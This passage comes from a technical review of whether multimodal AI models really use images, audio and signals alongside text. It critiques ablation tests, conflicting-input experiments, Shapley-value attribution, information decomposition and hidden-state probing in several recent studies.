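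Some forecasting models combine past values with written reports, such as disease bulletins or market news. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics or Structure?*, checked whether three of them, Aurora, MM-TSFlib and TaTS, used what the reports said. They replaced the text with nothing, a fixed phrase, a report from another date, a report on another subject, or a sentence listing the future values that the model was supposed to predict. The table shows how much the average forecasting error changed:

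| Change | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the text (largest effect) | 0.03% | 0.16% | under 0.01% |
| Switch off the text component | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.54% |
| Set an extra column of numbers to zero | 0.00% | +1.52% | +20.16% |

For MM-TSFlib and TaTS, switching off the text component made forecasts worse, which researchers had taken as evidence that text helps. The last row points to another explanation. The dataset includes a column of simple forecasts calculated from past values, and both systems mix it into their output:

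final forecast = (1 − w) × model output + w × column

In TaTS, w is 0.5, so half of every forecast comes directly from this column. In MM-TSFlib, w is 0.1, and the system adds the encoded text to the column before mixing. The switch that turns off the text also turns off the column, so in the usual comparison, a benefit that comes from numbers appears to come from the text.

The evidence is strongest for MM-TSFlib, where removing the column alone accounts for most of the loss. In TaTS, setting the column to zero roughly halves the forecasts, which itself adds error, so the 20% figure overstates the column's value. The evidence against the text in TaTS comes from the first row. Aurora doesn't use the column, and its text component brought no benefit in this test.

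Sridhar and colleagues found that the text encoders produced nearly identical vectors for successive reports, so the reports may have offered little to learn from. The encoders also stayed frozen during training and represent numbers poorly, which could explain why even the future values made no difference. The result applies to this dataset and this type of model.

### Possible reasons for success and failure

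Label imbalance can make a model look better or worse at using its signal than it is. In PhysioBench, MMedS-Llama3-8B answered 50.8% of questions correctly when given only the questions and options, compared with 40.2% for random guessing. Its macro-F1, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, was 0.254, below the 0.363 for guessing. The model probably gained its accuracy by favouring common answers.

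In Lotus, imbalance has the opposite effect. Without a usable signal, its accuracy on sleep stages is 64% of its original accuracy, almost the same fraction as Foo and colleagues found for audio models on MMAU. After correcting for random guessing among seven stages (14.3%), the fraction is 55%. But if the baseline is always giving the most common answer, the fraction is zero. The first two figures suggest that Lotus can do much of the task without EEG, when it can only repeat the most common stage.

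Information can also leak through the prompt, and this may have happened in Lotus's activity tests. With the signal set to zero, Lotus scored 32.2% on 8,222 examples. Do and colleagues always used the model's most likely output, so identical inputs should produce identical answers, and a constant answer can be right at most 28.3% of the time. Something else in the input must therefore have differed between examples. The activity data came from OpenTSLM, which puts each series' average and spread in the prompt. If Lotus does the same, those numbers could help it tell running from sitting, but this is a conjecture.

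The ECG questions in the same study have a similar weakness. The prompt can include the patient's age and sex, whether they have a pacemaker, and notes on the recording's quality. Lotus answered 33.2% of these questions correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model with no training on the task, got 31.8% right. Do and colleagues did not test Lotus on corrupted ECGs, so their results can't show how much of its score came from the ECGs themselves.

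Better encoders probably help. Divo and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise the four actions in each movement series, then gave Qwen3-8B the predicted action names as text. Without further training, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 81.0% of the yes/no questions and 88.0% of the multiple-choice questions, almost the same as its scores with the true action names. The language model could therefore handle the questions once it was given the actions. This system had an advantage over the others because its classifier learned from labelled actions and received each series already cut into four parts.

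PhysioBench supports the same conclusion. Simple classifiers attached to pretrained ECG encoders reached a macro-F1 of 0.58 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 for guessing. Across all four kinds of signal, the best language-based model not trained on the benchmark scored 0.376, barely above guessing at 0.363. The recordings contain usable information, but the classifiers had trained on the benchmark, so the gap can't be entirely due to the encoders. SLIP-1B improved from 50.9% to 67.3% on the paired questions with the same encoder design, which suggests that how a model learns to answer also matters.

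EEG-to-text may have failed where sleep staging worked partly because the two tasks have different outputs. A model trained to write whole sentences can greatly reduce its training loss by predicting common words and phrases without using the signal. It can gain much less this way when the answer is a single sleep stage, because it can learn little from the text beyond which stage is most common. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

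Changing the output did not by itself make the EEG useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to match sentence vectors on the older reading data, the BART-based model scored 0.0598 with EEG and 0.0596 with noise. The signal may be the larger obstacle, because the sentence a person is recalling barely changes the EEG, whereas slow waves can dominate a whole 30-second recording of deep sleep.

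## Conflicting inputs and scores that divide credit between text and signal

A conflict test gives a model a signal and a text that contradict each other, and records which one the answer follows. In a typical item, *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) pairs a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asks either what the image shows or what the caption says. Unlike in a test with a blank image, the model has usable information from both sources.

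### Text that contradicts the picture

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions about photographs, scanned documents, maths problems with figures, and the brands of web pages. For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote two texts for each question, one pointing to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. For an image of a pizza topped with green pepper, the false text mentioned "green broccoli florets". A third version used an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The prompt warned the model that the text might contain errors.

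Each model answered with the image alone, the text alone and both. The researchers kept the questions where the first two answers differed and calculated a text preference ratio:

text preference = answers matching the text / (answers matching the text + answers matching the image)

| Model | Photographs, true text | Photographs, false text | Documents, false text | Maths, false text | Web pages, false text |
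|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 50% | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13% | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88% | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 79% | 68% | 83% | 68% | 23% |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text". But a high ratio with true text is not a fault, because an image-only answer that disagrees with a true text is usually wrong. On documents, true text raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 53.6% to 90.8%. Worryingly, on photographs the same model followed false text almost as often as true text (85.5% against 86.3% of the time). Its accuracy fell from 79.5% without added text to 28.7% with false text.

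The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can hide part of the drop in accuracy. False text lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs by 35 points, but its text preference was only 29%. At least some of the answers that became wrong must therefore have matched neither the text nor the model's earlier answer from the image.

Several other factors changed the ratio:

- **Relevance.** Unrelated passages had little effect on most models' answers about photographs. When the researchers retrieved passages that shared words with the question, text preference rose with the closeness of the match, even though the passages had nothing to do with the image.
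- **Order.** In Phi-3.5, the one model tested this way, putting the text before the image increased text preference for true, false and irrelevant text. In that order the text's tokens can't attend to the image, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is the cause.
- **Size.** In LLaVA-NeXT, text preference with false text fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. On documents it barely moved, from 87.8% to 82.7%.
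- **Certainty.** Models tended to follow the source that had given them the more confident answer on its own.

Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text only lowered its average text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning was much more effective. After LLaVA-NeXT-7B was trained on 1,000 examples, some with true, false or irrelevant text, its accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy without added text fell by two points. The model could already interpret most of these photographs, so the training mainly changed which source it followed.

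### Tasks where models follow the image

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found no general preference for text. They built five sets of conflicts by changing an equation, a table of connections or a written description so that it no longer matched its picture. Their bias score is the percentage of answers that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text, excluding items the model got wrong even when image and text agreed. Across five models, the score ranged from 56.8 points towards the image (GPT-4o mini finding the roots of polynomials) to 74.4 points towards the text (Qwen2-VL-72B judging spatial relations in photographs).

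GPT-4o's results show that the better source does not always win:

| Task | Accuracy, text alone | Accuracy, image alone | Bias in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the function convex? | 94.1% | 92.5% | 65.2 towards text |
| Are two points in the graph connected? | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.3 towards image |
| What are the polynomial's roots? | 34.7% | 98.8% | 42.3 towards image |
| Physics and chemistry questions | 92.9% | 84.8% | 19.1 towards image |
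| Is this spatial relation true? | 98.8% | 67.7% | 6.9 towards image |

Following the image makes sense for the roots, since the plot marks them in red and GPT-4o solved only about a third of the equations. On the first two tasks, GPT-4o did well with either source but strongly preferred one source on the first task and the other on the second, so its ability to read each source can't explain its preferences.

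Qwen2-VL-72B's ability to use each input probably explains more of its preference for text. With only the photograph, it accepted 30.6% of the statements about spatial relations, all of which were true. With only the written description, it was right 97.5% of the time.

Difficulty also affected which input the models followed. They mostly followed the text for linear equations and simple graphs, but shifted towards the image for higher-degree polynomials and graphs with many connections. Solving an equation gets harder as its degree rises, but reading marked points off a plot doesn't necessarily get harder.

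Hua and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter models on five labelled image datasets. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision were biased towards the image, losing far more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the image. Qwen2.5-VL often gave the caption's label when asked about the small images in the CIFAR datasets, but was fairly balanced on the other datasets. Captions misled LLaVA-1.5 on two of the datasets. Most wrong answers named the object from the other source, so the models were confusing the two sources rather than failing to recognise the objects.

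### Why the results differ

The three studies gave models different tasks. Hua's prompts named the source to report, so one answer was clearly right. Pezeshkpour's prompts told the model to use both sources, so there was no right answer when the sources conflicted. Deng's questions were about the image, and the text added to supplement it might be wrong.

The text was also easier to use in *Words or Vision*, where GPT-4o wrote it to answer the question directly. In *Mixed Signals*, a model has to solve an equation or trace a path through a table of connections before it can answer from the text. Models may therefore have preferred text in one test and images in the other partly because the preferred source was easier to use.

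Following the text can also be the better policy, as with the radiologists' reports in Restrepo and colleagues' tests. Suppose a model reads yes-or-no facts from images correctly 80% of the time and receives texts that are right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, only the text is right in 19% of all cases (0.20 × 0.95), and only the image reading is right in 4% (0.80 × 0.05). Following the text is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or 83%. If only half the texts were right, it would be right in just 20% of disagreements.

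A prompt that presents a text as a caption suggests that the text is reliable, so a model's reliance on it may be reasonable. This defence is weaker for Deng and colleagues' results because their prompt included a warning, although it did not say how often the text would be wrong. Their web-page prompt went further, describing the screenshot as the primary information and mentioning possible attacks. The false text affected most models much less there, but the wording may not be the only reason, because in the published example the researchers added a false brand name to the page's text without removing the real one.

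Forcing a model to choose between conflicting inputs can hide that it detects the conflict. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues allowed "Mismatch" as an answer, GPT-4o distinguished matching from conflicting pairs with 68% to 87% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. The open models scored close to 50% on several tasks.

### Both sources survive inside the model

Hua and colleagues also probed the models' hidden states to look for the cause of the errors. After the early layers, probes could identify both the pictured object and the captioned one, whichever source the question was about. Other probes could detect whether the two matched, with accuracy close to 100% in the final layers. The models had therefore encoded the information they needed to answer correctly.

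Each source's influence on the hidden states varied. The researchers clustered the states without labels, then checked whether the clusters matched the images or the captions better. In Qwen2.5-VL, the states for one CIFAR dataset grouped by caption even when the question was about the image. For the photographs in Pascal VOC, where the model did well, they grouped by whichever source the question asked about. Across all models, datasets and questions, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with how much better the last layer's clusters matched the requested source than the other one. Some correlation is expected, because the model produces its answer from the last layer's states.

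The researchers obtained stronger evidence by multiplying the output of one attention head at a time by factors from −10 to 10, at the last token of the prompt. Amplifying some heads, which they call promotion heads, always made the model favour the same source, while amplifying others, called router heads, made it favour whichever source the question named. Multiplying the output of one router head in Qwen2.5-VL, found using Pascal VOC, by ten improved answers about both images and captions on nearly all the datasets. At least some of the errors therefore came from selecting the wrong source rather than from losing information from the right one.

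### Shapley values

A conflict test shows which source wins, but most inputs agree, and then both may contribute to the answer. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game, offer a way to divide the credit. For input j among n inputs,

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's score when it receives only the inputs in S. The result is j's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added.

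With only text and image, there are two orders. Suppose a model scores 25% with neither input, 45% with text, 27% with the image and 69% with both:

| Order | Text adds | Image adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | 45 − 25 = 20 | 69 − 45 = 24 |
| Image, then text | 69 − 27 = 42 | 27 − 25 = 2 |
| Average | 31 | 13 |

The two values add up to 44, the model's whole gain over having no input. Text alone adds 20 points and the image alone adds 2. The remaining 22 points appear only when the model has both, and the formula splits them equally.

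The image gets 30% of the credit (13 / 44), but removing it lowers the score by 24 points, or 55% of the 44-point gain. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the share of answers that came from the image.

An equal split also overstates the text's contribution, because the text includes the question. Suppose a model names the colour of a car perfectly when it has the photograph and the question, but scores zero if either is removed. The photograph and the question each get 50% of the credit, even though all the evidence about the colour came from the photograph.

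### MM-SHAP in generative models

MM-SHAP applies this idea to individual words and image patches. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, extended it to models that generate text. They mask random combinations of words and patches, and measure how the probability of each output token changes. They then average each input's contribution over the output, drop the minus signs and add up the totals:

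text share = Σ|φ| over text / (Σ|φ| over text + Σ|φ| over image)

To keep the comparison fair, they divide the image into about as many pieces as there are text tokens, usually 36. These are their results for four models with 7 billion parameters on 100 questions about photographs:

| Model | Accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation afterwards | Text share, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
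| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

On every dataset Parcalabescu and Frank tried, text received between 84% and 97% of the credit for answers. The image counted for more in explanations, though only slightly more in mPLUG-Owl3. They conclude that the models rely heavily on text. The answers were more sensitive to masking words than to masking image patches, but some of those words defined the task.

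MM-SHAP ignores the minus signs on contributions, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the text contributes +6, one half of the image +10 and the other half −8. The image's net contribution is 2 out of 8, or 25%, but MM-SHAP counts it as 18 out of 24, or 75%. Its shares measure the total size of each modality's contributions, whether they raise or lower the output.

In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) used the same method on MuChoMusic, the multiple-choice test about music. Audio received 23% of the credit in Qwen-Audio and 50% in MU-LLaMA, but Qwen-Audio was more accurate (44% compared with 30%). In MU-LLaMA, the negative contributions from audio were as strong as the positive ones, which raised the audio share without improving the answers.

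Qwen-Audio could still use the recording when the audio share was low. When it answered that a piece contained a bell, the audio that contributed to the word "bell" included the moment when the bell rang. The same pattern appeared in other questions about a single sound, though the researchers found only 13 such questions. The audio share rose to what is probably 73% (the paper prints "0.73%") when Qwen-Audio was asked to describe the music instead of choosing an option, so the share depends on the task as well as the model.

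*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) applies Shapley values to speech recognition from sound and lip movements. It excludes the prompt from the calculation, which avoids crediting the prompt for defining the task. The resulting scores measure the balance between sound and video, but not the influence of the prompt.

Credit can also be divided without removing any input. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) traces the score of each generated word back through the model, holding the attention weights fixed, and credits the positions the model attended to. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, words for the source of a sound, such as "baby", got 41% of their score from video positions and 5% from audio. Words describing the sound itself, such as "crying", got 26% from video and 9% from audio. Per position, audio contributed more than video to both kinds of word.

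This method avoids unfamiliar inputs, but like an attention map, it credits a generated word with any information the word holds about an earlier sound. In this model, about 40% of the score also went to fixed terms and to tokens before the video and audio, where attention sinks often occur.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Shapley values divide a joint gain between the inputs without showing how large it was. In *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, a survey of this research, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how much an input contributes from how much the inputs interact. Partial information decomposition measures both, using four quantities:

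- **Redundant information (R)** is available from either input. A photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog" gives the animal twice.
- **Unique information** is available from only one input, the image (U_V) or the text (U_T).
- **Synergistic information (S)** is available only from the two together.

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, a rule whose output depends on whether two inputs differ. Suppose a picture shows two lamps, exactly one of them lit, and the question asks about one lamp:

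| Lit lamp | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| left | Is the left lamp lit? | yes |
| left | Is the right lamp lit? | no |
| right | Is the left lamp lit? | no |
| right | Is the right lamp lit? | yes |

If all four cases are equally common, "yes" and "no" are equally likely given either the picture or the question alone. Together, the two inputs determine the answer, so they provide one bit of information about it, all of it synergistic. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives a similar case, in which one source holds a bit scrambled with random noise and the other holds the noise needed to unscramble it.

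Let I(V; Y) be the information that the image V gives about the answer Y, and let T be the text. Then

I(V, T; Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S

I(V; Y) = R + U_V

I(T; Y) = R + U_T

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the method also needs a definition of synergy. Synergy is usually defined as the real total minus the smallest total possible in any dataset where the image alone and the text alone have the same relationship to the answer as in the real data. For the lamps, the real total is one bit and the smallest is zero, so the synergy is one bit.

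*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) also states that I(V; Y | T) = U_V + S. The left side is what the image adds once the text is known, so a test that removes the image measures the image's unique information (U_V) and the synergy (S) together.

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies the method to 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Y is the model's own answer, right or wrong. To get the model's prediction from one input alone, Xiu and colleagues replaced the other input's vectors with random noise of the same average and spread. They then trained a small network to estimate the four quantities.

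Synergy made up a larger share of the total on MMBench, a general test, and POPE, which asks whether objects are present. Its share was smaller on Reefknot, which asks about relations between objects, and on the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, where text-unique information was higher. On MMBench, synergy was 1.11 bits in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 in Gemma-3-4B. On PMC-VQA, Gemma-3-4B had 1.86 bits of text-unique information, close to the maximum of 2 for four options, so its answers depended almost entirely on the text.

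Xiu and colleagues call Reefknot and PMC-VQA "knowledge-driven" because they think answers on these benchmarks depend more on knowledge stored in the backbone. This is plausible for PMC-VQA, which covers medicine, but less so for Reefknot, which includes a question about how a car and a window are related in a photograph. High text-unique information may also mean that models failed to interpret the image and relied on the wording of the options. Accuracy was typically 20 to 30 points lower on these two benchmarks.

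Models with more synergy also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. The correlation was 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA. Because synergy is part of what the image adds to the text, this agreement is reassuring but does not independently confirm the synergy scores.

They also followed LLaVA-1.5 through training. Synergy stayed low while only the projector was being trained and rose once instruction tuning began to update the backbone. It grew more in the 7B version, while text-unique information grew more in the 13B version.

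### How masking shapes the scores

Shapley values and information decomposition both need the model's output with part of the input missing, so they share the problems of replacing that part with silence, noise or a blank image. If a black image misled the model in the earlier Shapley example and lowered its text-only score from 45% to 35%, the credit for text would fall from 31 to 26 and the credit for the image would rise from 13 to 18. The image's share would grow from 30% to 41%, although the model would handle the intact inputs exactly as before.

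The size of the masked pieces also matters. Morais and Fuentes divide the audio into as many pieces as there are text tokens and mask pieces by silencing them. With 100 tokens, each piece of a ten-second clip lasts about a tenth of a second. Longer prompts make the pieces shorter, and pieces this short may contain no recognisable sound. Morais and Fuentes mention noise and an average of the neighbouring audio as alternatives to silence, and regard the best choice as an open problem.

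In the information decomposition, masking the text largely determines one of the main results. Without the question and options, the image gives no information about whether the answer is A, B, C or D. In an example from Xiu and colleagues, all four models gave each option a probability of 25% when the text was masked. If this happens throughout a benchmark, I(V; Y) is zero, so R and U_V must be zero too, and everything the image contributes counts as synergy. Xiu and colleagues did find that R and U_V were small in general, but this reflects the multiple-choice format more than how the models use images.

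Masking the image with noise can change the split between text and synergy. If the noise disrupts a model that could have answered from the text, I(T; Y) falls while the total stays the same, so the difference is credited to the other terms, mostly synergy. The researchers also replaced a model's prediction with equal probabilities whenever the model gave the listed options too little weight. This has the same effect if the noise makes the model less likely to choose any of the options. Changing the threshold for this rule barely affected the results for the four models they checked. They did not report results with a different kind of mask, although Lan and colleagues' tests on POPE had shown that some models respond quite differently to noise and to a black image.

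## Probing hidden states for the signal

Masking part of an input can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the information removed. Probing avoids this because the input stays intact. If a probe can predict a property of the signal from the hidden states of new examples, those states contain information about that property, even if the model's answer is wrong.

### Building a probe

1. Choose a property, such as the number of objects in an image, and label every example with its true value.
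2. Choose a layer and a token position.
3. Run the model on each example and save the hidden state at that layer and position.
4. Train a classifier on most of the saved states, without changing the model.
5. Test the classifier on the remaining examples.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it gives each class c a score and picks the class with the highest one:

score(c) = w꜀ · h + b꜀

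Training sets the vector w꜀ and the number b꜀. Because the score is a weighted sum, this probe can only detect information that lies along fixed directions in the hidden states. A larger network used as the probe can detect more, but it may compute the property itself. For example, a large enough network could learn to count objects from raw pixels, so its success would not be evidence about the language model.

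The token position also matters. A probe on the image tokens tests whether the information is still available in the image's part of the sequence, while a probe on the last prompt token tests whether the information has reached the position where the model predicts its answer.

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, probed the last token's hidden state in four open models. They asked the models to count the objects in four sets of 1,170 artificial images, each showing one to nine objects on a white background. Logistic regression predicted the true count from the hidden state with an F1 score above 80%, and almost perfectly for Qwen3-VL-8B. Yet InternVL2-1B's own answers were correct only 24% to 30% of the time.

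The prompt gave no hint of the number, so the information must have come from the image. But that information may have been the total coloured area rather than a count. The objects had a fixed size, so a probe could estimate their number from the area they covered. El-Shangiti and colleagues also chose the best layer for each probe by its score on the test images, which makes the published scores slightly too high.

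### Controls

A hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can easily fit accidental patterns. To measure this, researchers shuffle the labels so that they no longer match the examples, then train and test the probe again. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this 1,000 times for each probe, using features from 14 image encoders, and counted a score with the correct labels as above chance if it beat 95% of the shuffled scores. A useless probe passes this test one time in 20, so if all 14 probes for a task were useless, 0.7 of them would pass on average.

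According to the paper, a score close to the shuffled level doesn't prove the information is missing. The main probes used the average over all patches of an image, which can hide details present in only a few patches.

Uneven labels can also make a probe look better than it is. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's count would be wrong, and reported an F1 score above 90% for InternVL2-1B. But this model was wrong about 74% of the time on the artificial images. If the F1 score is for the "wrong" class, a probe that always predicted "wrong" would score about 85%.

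A probe can also score well using only information from the question. Suppose half of 1,000 ECGs show atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and doctors looked at each trace before writing a question about it. The word "irregular" appears in 80% of the questions about fibrillation and 10% of the others. A probe on the question's last token could reach 85% accuracy by detecting this word, even if the model never received the ECGs.

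Researchers can check whether the probe is using information from the question rather than the ECG by running the model without the ECGs and training the same probe on the new hidden states. They can also ask the same question about every ECG. If the signal comes before the question, they can avoid the problem by probing the signal tokens, because the causal mask stops those tokens from attending to the question.

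An untrained model is another useful baseline. A network with random weights still passes on much of its input, so a probe may be able to read simple properties, such as the brightness of an image, from its hidden states. If the probe does no better on the trained model, training hasn't made the property easier to read.

### Information that the model fails to use

A successful probe shows that a particular classifier can decode information from one layer and position, but not that later layers use the information or that the answer depends on it. Hua and colleagues' probes, for instance, could identify the pictured object even in models that often named the object in the caption instead.

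In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared four image encoders with the complete models built by connecting each encoder to the language model Vicuna. In one task, the model sees one dot on a photograph and four lettered dots on another, and has to say which letter corresponds to the first dot. To test the encoder alone, they compared its vectors for the marked patches and chose the most similar pair. This method needs no training, and only one of the six tasks, depth, required a trained component.

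These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text:

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Choose the nearer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
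| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

On every task, each encoder did better alone than as part of a full model. Fu and colleagues repeated four of the tests on the image tokens inside the projector and backbone. The tokens kept most of the relevant information until the last layer, where the amount sometimes dropped sharply. The information therefore reached the backbone, but the full models' scores suggest that little of it affected the answers.

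The comparison exaggerates how badly the models use this information, because the encoder test skips part of the task. The researchers' code is given the dots' locations and programmed to compare them, while the full model has to find the dots, read their letters and interpret the question.

Fu and colleagues found that the models chose each answer letter about as often with a blank image as with the real one, and they suggest that the models ignore the images. But two runs can have the same mix of letters and still differ on individual questions. On the first task in the table, accuracy was eight points lower with the real images than with blank ones. Unless that gap is due to chance, the images must have changed some answers.

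To locate the problem, the researchers fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the backbone separately, using 5,000 examples per task and the same number of trainable parameters each time. Tuning the backbone gave the largest improvement on most tasks. Adding learned vectors to the prompt barely helped, so unclear prompts are unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers say the backbone was frozen when the models were built and only the projector learned from images, which makes the backbone's weakness less surprising. However, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, which were trained more fully on images, also did worse than their own encoders.

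To look for weaknesses, Chandhok et al. (2025) similarly compared models' answers with probes on the encoder, the projection and the backbone's output.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same gap using attention. Liu and colleagues used questions for which people had marked the part of the image containing the answer. In the deeper layers of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models, the marked region received more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

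These results show that the models often located the right region, but not that they could extract the information in it. A model may attend to a blurred street sign without encoding the text on it. Probing the hidden states for the correct answer would help determine whether the model encoded it.

### Editing a probed direction

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a probed direction by changing the hidden state along it. El-Shangiti and colleagues did this in InternVL2-1B, using the vectors that their logistic regression probe had learned for each count:

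u = (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

new h = h + α × RMS(h) × u

Here w_true is the probe's direction for the correct count, and w_answer is its direction for the count the model originally gave. RMS(h) is the typical size of the entries in h, and α sets the strength of the edit. If a model answers "four" when there are six objects, the edit moves the hidden state away from the probe's direction for four and towards the one for six.

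Editing the hidden states along the probed direction raised accuracy on images with varied colours and shapes from about 27% to about 46% at the best edit strength. On two other sets, accuracy rose by about six to eight points. Edits in random directions never helped, and larger ones did more harm. The probed direction can therefore influence the answer.

However, the researchers needed the correct count to calculate each edit, which effectively gave the model the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would count better if it paid more attention to what it had already encoded. A random direction is also a weak comparison because it is unlikely to point towards any number. A harder test would push the state towards a chosen wrong count and check whether the model gives that count.

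Another edit can be made without knowing the correct answer. If u is a unit vector along a probed direction, replacing the hidden state h with h − (h · u)u removes the component of h along u. If accuracy falls, the model may have been using that direction. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have ignored the direction or had the same information elsewhere.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the directions that probes use to predict the true count with those they use to predict the model's own answer. For two of the four kinds of probe, the directions were nearly at right angles. The researchers take this as a sign that the model encodes the right count but answers from something else. This is weak evidence, because Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 67% to 92% of the images, depending on the set, so its two probes were trained on mostly the same labels. Comparing two probes trained on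 exactly the same labels would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

When an error probe predicted a mistake, the researchers told the model it was wrong and asked again, which raised accuracy by about five points on average. Asking again about every image raised it by about four points.

### Mirage Probes

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a model's hidden states whether an answer given with an image relies on that image. Nobody can observe this directly, so they based their labels on how the model answers the same question without the image. Models often respond to such questions by describing a picture that isn't there.

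They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer. They left out the remaining cases, where the model answered confidently both times but differently.

GPT-4o-mini rephrased each question four times to keep the probe from relying on the topic. If some versions of a question produced mirage-like answers and others did not, one of each formed a pair. Both answers in a pair therefore concerned the same image and nearly the same question.

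The researchers trained classifiers on these pairs and tested them on a separate set of labelled answers, half of them mirage-like, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy for two models. The text classifier received only the words of the model's response. The difference probe used the model's hidden states with the image minus its hidden states without the image.

| Model and benchmark | Linear probe | Text classifier | Difference probe |
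|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

Pairing the training examples matters, because with unpaired examples the text classifier scored 81.5% for Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro and the linear probe scored only 65.1%.

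Ben-Levi and colleagues state that the linear probe always beat the text classifier when both were trained on paired data. In their appendix, however, a probe on the output of Ovis's feed-forward networks scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the classifier's 66.7%. The paired data had only 18 samples, so neither figure is reliable. The text classifier also never received the questions, and a small change in a question's wording may determine whether the model detects that the image is missing.

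The difference probe's high scores may be partly circular. If the hidden states it uses from the run without the image come from the model's response, they include the refusal that produced the "non-mirage-like" label, and the probe would only have to detect that refusal.

Even a perfect probe would be limited evidence of image use, because the label it predicts is only a proxy. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and gives a similarly worded "yes" when the X-ray is missing. The first answer is labeled mirage-like, although it may have come from a careful reading of the X-ray. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that reports a missing image may still answer from the question alone when the image is present. The probes are better evidence about how a model would behave without the image than about whether it used the image it had.

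Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest two kinds of mirage, one where the model answers from the text and one where it constructs a false image internally. They measured how much the question raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro, but two-thirds as likely on VQA-RAD. From this, they hypothesize that VQA-RAD mirages come from false images. VQA-RAD also differs in format, with free-form and yes-or-no questions, while the other two benchmarks are multiple choice.

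### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Much of the image may be missing from many of the tokens that represent it. Fan and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens with each other, across photographs and with the backbone's word vectors, just before they entered the backbone. They sorted them into three groups:

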